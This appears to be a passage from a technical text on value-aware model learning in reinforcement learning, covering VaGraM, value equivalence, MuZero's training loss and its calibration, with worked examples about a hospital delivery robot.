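Suppose the delivery robot's state consists of its distance to the ward and its battery charge. At the observed next state, 10 metres away with 60% charge, the value falls by 3 for every extra metre and rises by 0.5 for every extra percentage point of charge. The squared slopes are 9 and 0.25.

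| Predicted next state | Squared error | Squared value error (first order) | VaGraM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m, 60% charge | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 m, 62% charge | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 m, 120% charge | 3,700 | 0 | 1,800 |

Plain squared error penalises the second prediction more than the first, even though the first changes the value three times as much. It also adds metres to percentage points, so the ranking would change if the designers measured distance in centimetres. The slopes convert both errors into units of return. The third prediction is impossible, but the effects of its two errors on value cancel, so it would look perfect without the upper bound.

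If the value function's slope is nonzero in every state dimension, the VaGraM loss is lowest only when the prediction equals the observed state. A model with enough capacity therefore learns to make about the same predictions as one trained for accuracy, and the weights matter only when the model can't predict every dimension accurately.

The derivation assumes nearly deterministic transitions, and the robot's lift violates that assumption. After one try the robot is either upstairs or still in the lobby. A model that must predict a single state may put it between floors, where the slope at either observed state is of little use for estimating the error's effect on value.

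### Gains with small models and irrelevant inputs

The main test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and MBPO, a Dyna-style agent that trains on short simulated rollouts. The experimenters changed only the model's loss, from maximum likelihood to VaGraM, and repeated each comparison 16 times. With MBPO's usual networks of four layers of 200 neurons, the two losses worked equally well. With two layers of 64 neurons, the agent using maximum likelihood could not keep the robot upright even briefly, while the agent using VaGraM kept almost its original performance.

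The experimenters also added erratically changing numbers, irrelevant to the task, to the observations. With five of them, both methods still worked. With 15, VaGraM earned much more reward. With 20, neither method consistently kept the robot stable, because there was too little data for the value function to learn which numbers mattered. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they estimated their weights from a learned value function.

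Part of VaGraM's gain with small networks comes from predicting a single next state, whereas the likelihood baseline predicts a distribution. A baseline that also predicted a single state, trained on squared error, did significantly better than the likelihood baseline with small networks, though it became unstable over long training. VaGraM still outperformed this squared-error baseline, which failed completely when there were many irrelevant inputs. The case for value weighting is therefore strongest when much of what the agent observes is irrelevant.

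VaGraM had mixed results on other simulated robots. After the experimenters corrected a bug in their code, it matched MBPO on half-cheetah and a two-legged walker but was unstable on Ant, a four-legged robot. The value function's slope varied sharply from one data point to the next on Ant, so a few transitions could dominate the loss, even though the method already clipped the largest slopes. Normalising the value network removed the instability but made performance worse on the other two tasks.

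Early in training, the value function's slopes are unreliable everywhere, and a bad value estimate can lead to a bad model, which then makes the estimate worse. To prevent this, the experimenters at first trained the value function only on real transitions, then raised the share of simulated transitions to 95% over 40,000 real steps.

### Does the state prediction still need an anchor?

Later work suggests that value-aware losses need an additional loss to keep training stable. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-AC*, traced the earlier failures of the iterative loss largely to the design of the model. They had the model predict in a learned code and added a second loss that trained it to predict its own next code. Training was stable with this second loss, but without it they could not stop the iterative method from diverging, even on a fairly easy walking task.

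They then compared value-aware training with the second loss alone, which ignores value, on three simulated robots with eight runs each. Value-awareness helped only on the hardest, a running humanoid, and did no harm on the others. That fits the theory, since the humanoid is the hardest to model fully. But when Voelcker and colleagues shrank the networks, no small model beat random behaviour on the humanoid, and on the harder of the other two tasks, performance fell more with the iterative loss than with the rival value-aware loss. Value-awareness should help most when networks are small, so the Hopper result may not hold for every version of the idea.

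Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, encountered the same problem in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. If the loss constrains only the value of a predicted state, the state itself can drift away from the data, and the errors compound. Their method, ROMI, therefore trains the model by weighted likelihood and uses a value-aware loss only to adjust each transition's weight. When they trained on the value-aware loss directly, without the likelihood part, prediction error rose at every rollout length they tested and performance fell, on both datasets they tried.

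ROMI also makes its value target pessimistic by using the lowest value found among states near the observed next state, which discourages the policy from exploiting the model's errors. Across 12 standard datasets, ROMI scored 953.5 in total, compared with 927.5 for the next-best method and 804.1 for RAMBO, an earlier pessimistic method. These totals don't isolate the effect of value-awareness, because the methods differ in other ways too.

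Value weights also go out of date when the policy or reward function changes, because the slopes of the value function depend on both. If the hospital asks its robot to report broken lamps, a model trained with a weight near zero on lamps may predict them badly. The stored transitions still record the lamps, so the designers can retrain the model with new weights if they notice that the task has changed.

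### Weights from the policy, targets from the agent

Some methods weight errors by their effect on the policy instead. Policy-aware model learning fits the model so that the policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy to raise its return, is the same in the model as in the environment. A similar method weights each recorded transition by its influence on that gradient. According to *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, neither method had shown strong results beyond toy problems as of 2022.

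A recent variant uses the advantage $\hat{A}$, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) multiplies each transition's likelihood loss by max(0, 1 + λ$\hat{A}$), then rescales the weights within each batch. At λ = 0.5, an advantage of 2 gives a weight of 2 before rescaling, and an advantage of −2 gives a weight of 0. This weighting makes sense for predicting how cooperating agents will behave when they follow their current strategy, which is the paper's purpose. It would be risky in a planner's model because it removes transitions that turned out badly, so a robot could end up planning with a model that had hardly been trained on collisions. VaGraM instead squares the slope, so errors count equally whether they raise or lower the value.

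Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, use no numerical weights. Their method, agent-authored world modelling, is for language agents, which are language models that act by reading and writing text. Before acting, the agent writes three beliefs about how the environment works and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A second language model then corrects the beliefs and answers the questions using relevant transitions found by searching other episodes. The agent trains on the resulting text, then on a few demonstrations, and finally by reinforcement learning.

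Cai and colleagues compared this with training the agent to predict its next observation. They tested both methods on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and on a simulated shopping site (WebShop). The table gives average success rates over three runs for agents with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training before demonstrations | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
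|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.6% | 59.4% | 70.6% |
| Predict next observation | 76.8% | 86.7% | 67.2% | 73.2% |
| Agent-authored targets | 83.1% | 90.1% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

The agent's own beliefs and questions account for part of the gain. Without reinforcement learning, the smaller agent succeeded on 24.7% of ALFWorld tasks with the full method and 18.0% when the second model wrote its text without those beliefs and questions. The method still outperformed next-observation prediction when both used the same amount of training text, and when the 7-billion-parameter agent wrote its own targets.

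Unlike a recorded observation, a written target can be wrong. Three language-model judges found that the transitions supported the claims in the targets in 80% of sampled cases. Human raters, who checked a smaller sample, found support in 70%. The agent also states its beliefs and questions only once, before training, so the targets don't change as its needs change during training. Cai and colleagues suggest having the agent restate them after each round of training.

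## Value equivalence: when two models are the same to a planner

Many different models can have a value-aware loss of zero, and to the planner they are all the same as the true one. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues gave this relation a definition. Let Π be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to Π and $\mathcal{V}$ if they produce the same Bellman updates:

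$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

$\mathcal{T}_\pi$ is the update that uses the first model's rewards and probabilities, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the update that uses the second's. Usually the first model is the environment itself. A planner that considers only policies in Π and updates only functions in $\mathcal{V}$ gets identical results from both models. The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can be a planner's rough intermediate estimates as well as true values.

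The definition leads directly to a loss, which adds up the differences between the updates:

$$\ell(\tilde{m}) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \big\| \mathcal{T}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \big\|$$

Here $\tilde{m}$ is the learned model, and the bars stand for a measure of size such as the sum of squares over states. The designers don't know the true update, so they estimate it by averaging $r + \gamma v(s')$ over the recorded transitions from each starting state, then compare that average with the model's update. This loss sums the errors over all the functions in the set, whereas Farahmand and colleagues' 2017 loss uses only the function with the largest error. In both cases, the designers decide what the model is for by choosing the set.

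### Three outcomes with the same average

Suppose the hospital robot can take a shortcut through a busy ward. It may knock into a patient and lose the parcel, deliver it slowly, or deliver it quickly. The reward counts deliveries and ignores injuries, so a collision is worth 0 only because the parcel doesn't arrive.

| Outcome | Chance in the world | Chance in the model | Value | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
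| Collision | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Slow delivery | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Fast delivery | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The expected value of the shortcut is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the world and 1 × 5 = 5 in the model, so the model is perfect for planning deliveries. But the expected harm is −50 in the world and 0 in the model, so anyone who used the model to check the shortcut's safety would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Maximum likelihood would rule out this model at the first collision, because the model assigns collisions zero probability.

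The world and the model give a function the same expected value exactly when its middle value is halfway between the other two. The values 0, 5 and 10 meet this condition and the harm scores do not. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model equivalent for some functions is also equivalent for every weighted sum of them, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the expectations. The definition does not constrain the model on functions outside those sums, so its error can be as large as the harm is. The set of equivalent models shrinks as designers add functions to $\mathcal{V}$. Adding the harm scores would leave only the true probabilities, but the designers would have to anticipate the harm to add them.

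Policies are easier to cover than functions. If the robot has four actions, four policies are enough, each always taking a different action. A model that gives the right updates for those four gives the right updates for every policy, since any other policy is a mixture of them in each state.

### How maximum likelihood can miss an equivalent model

When a model class contains a value-equivalent model but not the true one, maximum likelihood may not select the value-equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with a three-state environment. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives in state 1, and it always returns there from states 2 and 3. In state 1, it chooses between actions *a* and *b*, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there.

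Now restrict the model so that, for each action taken in state 1, it must give states 1 and 3 the same probability. The following numbers fit their set-up:

| | *a*: to state 1 | *a*: to state 2 | *a*: to state 3 | *b*: to state 1 | *b*: to state 2 | *b*: to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
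| Value equivalent | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of state 2 exactly right and splits the rest evenly between states 1 and 3, which makes *b* look better than *a* even though *a* is better. The value-equivalent model gets the probability of state 1 right and the other two badly wrong, but these errors don't affect its value estimates because states 2 and 3 are always worth the same.

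Requiring equivalence for just one function is enough to pick out the good model. The function is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. After one Bellman update, states 2 and 3 have equal values, and they stay equal in every later update. Every function the planner produces from then on is therefore a weighted sum of that one function and a constant, and all models give the same expected value for a constant because probabilities add up to 1. So in this environment, the designers could know in advance which functions planning would require.

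An example from Grimm and colleagues shows that value equivalence can help even when no model in the class is equivalent. They set the true chance of staying in state 1 at 0.6 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*. Two equal probabilities can't exceed 0.5 each, so the class can't represent 0.6. The model with the lowest value-equivalence loss assigns *a* a probability of 0.5, the closest it can get, and still ranks *a* first. Maximum likelihood assigns *a* 0.3 and chooses *b*. The example depends on an awkward restriction chosen to make the point, so it doesn't show how often value equivalence helps.

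### Four rooms, catch and cart-pole

Grimm and colleagues tested more ordinary restrictions in experiments on three small tasks. In four rooms, an agent crosses a grid of 68 cells to reach a rewarding corner, and one move in ten goes in the wrong direction. In catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and there are 250 states. The third task was cart-pole. For each task, they gathered data with random actions, fitted one model for likelihood and another for value equivalence, computed a policy from each model, and measured how well each policy did in the real task.

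They limited capacity through the rank of the model's transition matrices. With rank *k*, the model has only *k* distributions over next states for each action, and every state's transitions must be a mixture of those distributions. In the four-rooms environment, a model of rank 68 can represent any dynamics, while one of rank 5 has to merge many transition patterns.

In the first set of comparisons, on four rooms and catch, $\mathcal{V}$ consisted of the true value functions of randomly generated policies. In the main results, averaged over 30 runs, the value-equivalent models led to better policies at every capacity and for every number of functions, and the advantage was largest for the most restricted models. This comparison favors value equivalence because Grimm and colleagues computed those value functions from the true dynamics, which a learning agent doesn't have.

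A second set of comparisons avoids that problem by using functions the agent can represent. For catch, Grimm and colleagues grouped similar states into clusters and had the agent assign one value to each cluster. Two models with the same transition probabilities between clusters are interchangeable for this agent, so $\mathcal{V}$ needs only one function per cluster. For cart-pole, $\mathcal{V}$ consisted of five small neural networks with random weights, redrawn at every training step, and the comparison model was trained to minimise squared error in predicting the next state. The models trained for value equivalence again did better, in some cases by a wide margin.

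These results support the claim that a small model should use its capacity for what planning requires. But they come from tiny tasks with data from random play, and Voelcker and colleagues later failed to train any small value-aware model on the simulated humanoid, so the advantage may not scale.

### Proper value equivalence

Choosing $\mathcal{V}$ is awkward. With too few functions, the planner may need one that the model gets wrong, and with all possible functions, only the true model qualifies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the choice. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies Π if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the world:

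$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

Equivalently, one Bellman update in the model leaves the policy's true value function unchanged, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v_\pi = v_\pi$. This definition tests each policy only on its own value function, not on every function in $\mathcal{V}$ as the original definition does.

Very strange models can pass. Suppose a patrol robot shuttles for ever between wards A and B, earning 1 each time it leaves A and 0 each time it leaves B. At γ = 0.9 its value is 5.26 in A and 4.74 in B. Now take a model in which the robot never moves and instead earns 0.526 per step for sitting in A, or 0.474 for sitting in B. Both values come out exactly right. The false rewards compensate for the false movements. (This is a two-state case of what Grimm and colleagues call a false ring.)

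The patrol robot has only one policy, so its model's errors can cancel easily. When a robot has a choice of policies, the errors must cancel for every policy at once, which is still possible. In the shortcut example, suppose the trip ends at whichever outcome occurs. The outcomes are then worth 0, 5 and 10 whatever the robot does elsewhere, so replacing collisions and fast deliveries with slow ones in the model leaves every policy's value unchanged. Grimm and colleagues sampled a model of the four rooms grid that was proper value equivalent for all policies and found that it contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids.

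The general reason is that the value functions of policies are usually a small part of all possible functions, and the model has to be right only about them. Irrelevant details are the easiest to get wrong. A model may predict that a lamp is permanently off, as long as the policies in Π ignore the lamp as well. (A policy that stops the robot whenever the lamp is on has a value that depends on the lamp, and the model would get that value wrong.)

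A planner loses no return by using a model that preserves the values of all deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state. Let π̃ be a deterministic policy that is best in the model, and suppose some other policy beats it in the world. Some deterministic policy is optimal in the world, so we can assume the other policy is deterministic, and the model gives both policies their true values. The other policy would therefore beat π̃ in the model too, which contradicts the choice of π̃. This argument doesn't require the model to predict correctly which states the agent will visit.

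Without further information, designers have to require the model to give the right values for every deterministic policy. Any policy they leave out might be the only optimal one, and the model could undervalue it. But four rooms, with 68 states and four actions, has 4⁶⁸ deterministic policies, or about 10⁴¹. That is too many to check, and practical methods use far fewer. MuZero's training loss, with some simplifications, controls the proper value-equivalence error for only the policy that gathers the data.

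The looser requirement helps small models. When Grimm and colleagues lowered the rank of their four-rooms models, planning worked better with models trained to preserve only the values of deterministic policies than with models trained to preserve the values of all policies, including stochastic ones. The looser requirement accepts more models, so a small network is more likely to be able to represent one of them.

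*VPFlow* applies a similar idea to agents that receive a goal. Its model may predict any future state that has the same value for that goal as the real one. For a robot heading to the pharmacy, two places five minutes from the pharmacy are interchangeable, but they may not be if the robot is heading somewhere else.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes a fixed reward. If the reward changes, an equivalent model can go out of date, just as value weights can. For example, if the hospital starts to count a collision as −100, the shortcut's true expected value falls to −45 (0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × 10), but the shortcut model still predicts 5.

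Even when the rewards stay the same, the guarantee covers only their expected total. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) examines agents that also care about the spread of their returns. In its example, one action is safe and the other is a gamble with an average return of zero. A proper value-equivalent model can represent the gamble as a guaranteed return of zero, so a cautious agent planning with that model has no reason to avoid the gamble.

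Kastner and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends only to agents whose objective is an increasing function of the expected return. For an agent that instead maximises the average of its worst 5% of returns, they construct an environment in which planning with a proper value-equivalent model lowers the agent's performance, in every state, by at least 95% of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the most that rewards of size $R_{\max}$ can add up to. This is a worst case, but the agent's reward function is correct in it. A hospital that wanted to be cautious could therefore get a poor plan from a model that preserved only average returns, even if its reward function left nothing out.

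The theory also treats the policies and functions as known, but an agent is still learning both. Grimm and colleagues partly address this by showing that an agent can train the model on its successive estimates, with an error that shrinks as the estimates approach the true values. The policy is harder to determine because it changes as the agent improves. Rawat points out that training a model purely on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy has changed.

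Equivalence also makes it hard to work out what an agent believes. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) treats this as an obstacle to interpreting trained agents, since different world models can produce the same values and optimal policies. The shortcut model and the true one lead to the same routes, so an observer who sees only the robot's choices can't tell whether it expects collisions.

### What approximate equivalence guarantees

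No learned model is exactly equivalent. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) replaces the equality with a tolerance. A model qualifies if *k* successive Bellman updates in the model give results within ε of those from *k* updates in the world, in every state and for every chosen policy and function.

Suppose the designers train the model on estimates of every policy's value function, and no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon_v$. Then the policy that is best in the model, $\tilde{\pi}^*$, satisfies

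$$\big\|v^* - v_{\tilde{\pi}^*}\big\| \;\le\; \frac{2\,(\varepsilon + 2\gamma^k \epsilon_v)}{1-\gamma^k}$$

The left side is the most return the agent can lose, from any starting state, by following $\tilde{\pi}^*$ instead of a truly optimal policy.

In the hospital, suppose γ = 0.9, the upper floor is worth 10, updates are one step (*k* = 1), and the tolerance is 0.1. With perfect value functions, the robot loses at most 2. If the value estimates can be off by 0.5, the limit rises to 20, which is almost useless because it is twice what the upper floor is worth. Comparing ten updates at a time lowers the limit to about 1.4, but only if the model stays within 0.1 after ten steps, which is much harder to achieve. The result therefore shows which errors matter and how they combine, but it will rarely give a useful guarantee for a real agent.

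The designers may also train on functions that don't estimate values. The bound then includes the distance from each policy's value function to the nearest weighted sum of the training functions. Larger weights can reduce this distance, but they also magnify ε.

None of this limits harm that the reward leaves out. For the shortcut model, ε and $\epsilon_v$ are both zero and the robot loses no return, yet the model's prediction of harm is off by 50.

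Training a small model on more functions can make it worse for planning. Grimm and colleagues trained four-rooms models of different ranks on between 1 and 19 random functions and measured how well each model planned, averaging over ten runs. Among some of the lowest-capacity models, those trained on fewer functions planned better, because trying to fit many functions left the model with larger errors on all of them. Adding a harm score to a small model's training could therefore make its delivery plans worse, and the model might still predict the harm poorly.

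## MuZero, a model trained only on reward, value and policy

MuZero applies value equivalence in large neural networks, although DeepMind published it a year before Grimm and colleagues defined the idea in general terms. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and needs a simulator of the game's rules to work out where each move leads. MuZero learns a model to replace the simulator, so it can also plan in Atari video games without knowing their rules.

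Earlier model-based agents had done poorly at Atari. Most predicted the screen, or an encoding detailed enough to reconstruct it. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that such models use most of their capacity for detail that may not matter for play. Their model, MuZero, predicts only reward, value and policy.

### Three functions and a search

The model has three parts, which share one set of parameters θ:

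$$z^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad (\hat r^k, z^k) = g_\theta(z^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (\hat p^k, \hat v^k) = f_\theta(z^k)$$

The encoder $h$ turns recent observations into a *hidden state* $z^0$, which is a list of numbers. In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and 32 actions. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction heads $f$ take a hidden state and return a value and a policy. To look three actions ahead, the agent encodes the recent observations once and applies $g$ three times, without producing a picture of any future screen or board.

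MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures from the current hidden state. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at every node the action with the highest score:

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\hat p(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $Q(z,a)$ is the average return from earlier simulations after action $a$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $N(z,a)$ is the number of simulations that took action $a$. The probability $\hat p(a \mid z)$ from the policy head is called the *policy prior*. The factor $c$ stays close to 1.25 in searches of the size MuZero uses. The second term favours actions that have a high prior and few visits.

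When a simulation reaches an action that the search hasn't tried, it calls $g$ once for the reward and the new hidden state, and $f$ once for that state's policy and value. It then updates the average values along its path. DeepMind ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. After the last simulation, the agent picks an action at random, favouring those that more simulations took.

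MuZero uses the rules of the game only at the root of the search tree, where it excludes moves that are illegal in the real position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy head, which has learned to give illegal moves almost no probability. The search can continue past the end of a game, and DeepMind trained the network to keep predicting the same value there.

### A loss with no target for the hidden state

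For training, the agent takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation and runs the model forward through the actions it really took. DeepMind used K = 5 imagined steps. The loss adds up the errors in the predictions:

$$L_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\hat p^{k}) + \ell^{v}(G_{t+k},\hat v^{k})\Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r^{k}) + c'\|\theta\|^2$$

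The last term discourages large parameters. The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the share of simulations each action got when the agent searched from the real observation at that step, so the policy head learns to imitate the search. In board games, the value target $G_{t+k}$ is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next $n$ real rewards plus the search's estimate of the value after that.

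Suppose the hospital robot calls the lift, rides up, rolls along a corridor and delivers a parcel. Starting from its encoding of the lobby, the model must predict rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 9, as well as the correct values and action probabilities at each step.

No term in the loss compares $z^1, \dots, z^K$ with anything. Training changes the hidden states only through errors in the three predictions, so any hidden state works if $f$ and $g$ can compute the right predictions from it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". In the earlier shortcut example, MuZero could represent the outcome by a single hidden state with a value of 5, which stands for neither a collision nor a fast delivery.

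A hidden state may still describe the world if the predictions require it. Predicting who will win at Go probably takes a lot of information about the board. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with an added decoder that turns hidden states back into observations. In Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards followed the real game even after many imagined moves, though they became blurred. In three Atari games, the decoded images stayed close to the real ones for about five steps, the number used in training, and then deteriorated. The decoder's loss also trained the hidden states to keep visual information, so the hidden states of plain MuZero may describe the world less well.

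*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined MuZero on *Mountain Car*, a simple task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The paper compared the hidden states MuZero predicted along a route with its encoder's codes for the real observations on that route. The two paths should have represented the same events, but they diverged, which can happen when a model is trained without a decoder.

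### Results in games, and what followed

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi without being given the rules, and did slightly better in Go with less computation per position. It also set a record on 57 Atari games. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%.

| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
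| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by searching old positions again with the newest network, which gives it fresh targets.

These scores don't measure how much of the success comes from planning with the model. In Go, the trained MuZero matched search with a perfect model even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than its searches in training. In Atari, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well with just one, which amounts to following the policy head without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model is less accurate.

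The search seems to matter more in training than at test time. When Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search and replaced MuZero's objective with Q-learning on Ms. Pacman, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that in most environments, search helped MuZero mainly by producing better policy targets and more informative data. Searching at test time improved performance in unfamiliar situations only slightly, and only when the model was highly accurate.

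*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from much less data. After two hours of play per game on 26 Atari games, it reached a median of 116% and a mean of 190% of human scores, and it beat the human score in 14 games. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), EfficientZero adds a consistency loss and predicts rewards summed over several steps. The consistency loss trains the model to predict its own next code, as TD-MPC2 does, so EfficientZero is no longer trained only on reward, value and policy.

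*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control and outperformed DreamerV3, whose model is trained for accuracy. The margin was large when data were limited and narrowed as the agents got more data. Theorists have also begun to study this kind of training in simple settings, such as systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise (*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, 2026).

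### Equivalence for one policy

Why should predicting rewards and values give a model that is good for planning? Grimm and colleagues answer with proper value equivalence, the condition that each chosen policy has the same value in the model as in the world. Let π be the policy that gathers the data and $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^K v_\pi$ the result of applying K of the model's Bellman updates to π's true value function. They prove that

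$$\big\|v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^K v_\pi\big\|^2 \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}[L_t]$$

The left side is zero when the model is equivalent for π, so a low loss limits how far the model can be from equivalence.

Grimm and colleagues simplify MuZero for their proof. They ignore the policy term, use squared error for reward and value, and treat the search's value estimates as the value head's own. The average squared error on individual outcomes is at least as large as the squared error of the averages, so a low loss forces the model's average rewards and values to be close to the real ones at every imagined step. They use the remaining differences to bound the error in the K-step update, assuming that the largest error in the value function is at most $g$ times its typical size.

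The constant $C$ can be large. With five imagined steps, ten-step value targets and DeepMind's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the formula for $C$ gives about 4,800 even in the best case, $g = 1$. A loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the error on the left is below about 7. The inequality explains what the training aims at, but it is too loose to guarantee that a trained model is accurate.

It also weights states by how often the data-gathering policy visits them, and it covers only that policy, whereas optimal planning generally requires the full set of deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues therefore proposed a modification that covers a few more. The agent occasionally stores its current policy and value function, and an extra loss trains the model to predict the values of those past policies too. Since the data come from the present policy, the method reweights them to estimate what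 the old policies would have earned.

They tested this on all 57 Atari games with 500 million frames, one-fortieth of the original MuZero's experience, and describe the improvement in median score as small but significant. Their baseline didn't store old games, and they note that storing them might capture some of the same benefit. Past policies are usually worse than the present one, so covering them does little to ensure that the model is right about the better policies that planning is meant to find.

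### How the loss can prefer a wrong model

The inequality doesn't show whether the model with the lowest loss is the right one. Voelcker and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that, for models that predict probabilities, it isn't always. They call a loss *calibrated* if every model that minimises it achieves the designers' aim, which here is to get the expected value of the next state right.

The trouble comes from sampling. The agent has one recorded next state $s'$ and draws one next state $\hat s'$ from its model, then squares the difference in value. On average this gives

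$$\mathbb{E}\big(v(\hat s') - v(s')\big)^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}\,v(\hat s') - \mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,v(\hat s') + \mathrm{Var}\,v(s')$$

The first term on the right is the error the designers want to remove. The last term depends only on the world. The middle term is the variance of the model's predictions, which training can lower by making the model overconfident.

In the lobby example, the upper floor is worth 10, the lobby is worth 5, and the lift has room with probability 0.8. Suppose the model sets this probability to $q$. The squared difference is 25 when the sampled and recorded outcomes disagree and 0 when they agree, so the average loss is 25 × (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)) = 20 − 15q.

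| Model's probability q | Expected next value | Variance in the model | Loss | Loss minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 9.0 | 4.00 | 8.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 2.25 | 6.5 | 4.25 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |

The loss is lowest at q = 1, so training produces the overconfident model from the first section, in which the lift always has room. If the lift had room only 20% of the time, the same loss would push q to 0, making the model too pessimistic. With two possible outcomes, the model drops the less likely one, so a rare accident could disappear from its predictions.

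The inequality of Grimm and colleagues still holds in this example. A loss near zero would guarantee equivalence, but the loss can't fall below 5, and the wrong model reaches that minimum.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two next states from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting its contribution. The last column of the table shows the corrected loss, which is lowest at the true probability. Averaging more samples without the correction helps only partly. With four samples per recorded state, the uncorrected loss in this example is lowest at $q = 0.9$.

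MuZero also uses the loss to train the value function, and the correction doesn't fix this use. Even with a perfect model, the sampled robot is sometimes upstairs when the recorded robot stayed in the lobby, so the loss pulls the upper floor's value towards the lobby's. Since the sample and the record are independent, training on this loss alone would give both places a value of 9. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and learning values separately with ordinary Bellman-style updates.

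The original MuZero avoids both faults because its dynamics function is deterministic, so its predictions have no variance. (A 2022 extension by Antonoglou and colleagues uses a stochastic model but, as Voelcker and colleagues note, doesn't change the loss to account for the variance.) A deterministic model can also suit a random environment. Voelcker and colleagues prove that if states form a continuous space and their values vary continuously, some state always has exactly the right average value. In the lift example, that would be an imaginary state worth 9, neither upstairs nor in the lobby.

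The proof covers one step, and it shows that such a model exists without showing that training will find it. Longer plans are harder because a search with only one next state per action can't form a contingent plan, such as using the ramp if the lift turns out to be full.

On 1,000 small random environments with 50 states each, the corrected loss combined with separate value learning gave the most accurate values, except in nearly deterministic ones. Voelcker and colleagues then trained larger networks on seven tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly helped on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks.

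Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that stochastic predictions make it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors. On the humanoid, deterministic models did best when paired with a loss that trained only the model. Which kind works better therefore depends on the task, but there is good reason to correct the loss when using a stochastic model.

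### Testing the model on other policies

He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far MuZero's models are from value equivalence. They used three deterministic tasks, which avoids the calibration problem. They trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on lunar lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 10 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's network at several points in training.

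For a real state and a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the simulator gave:

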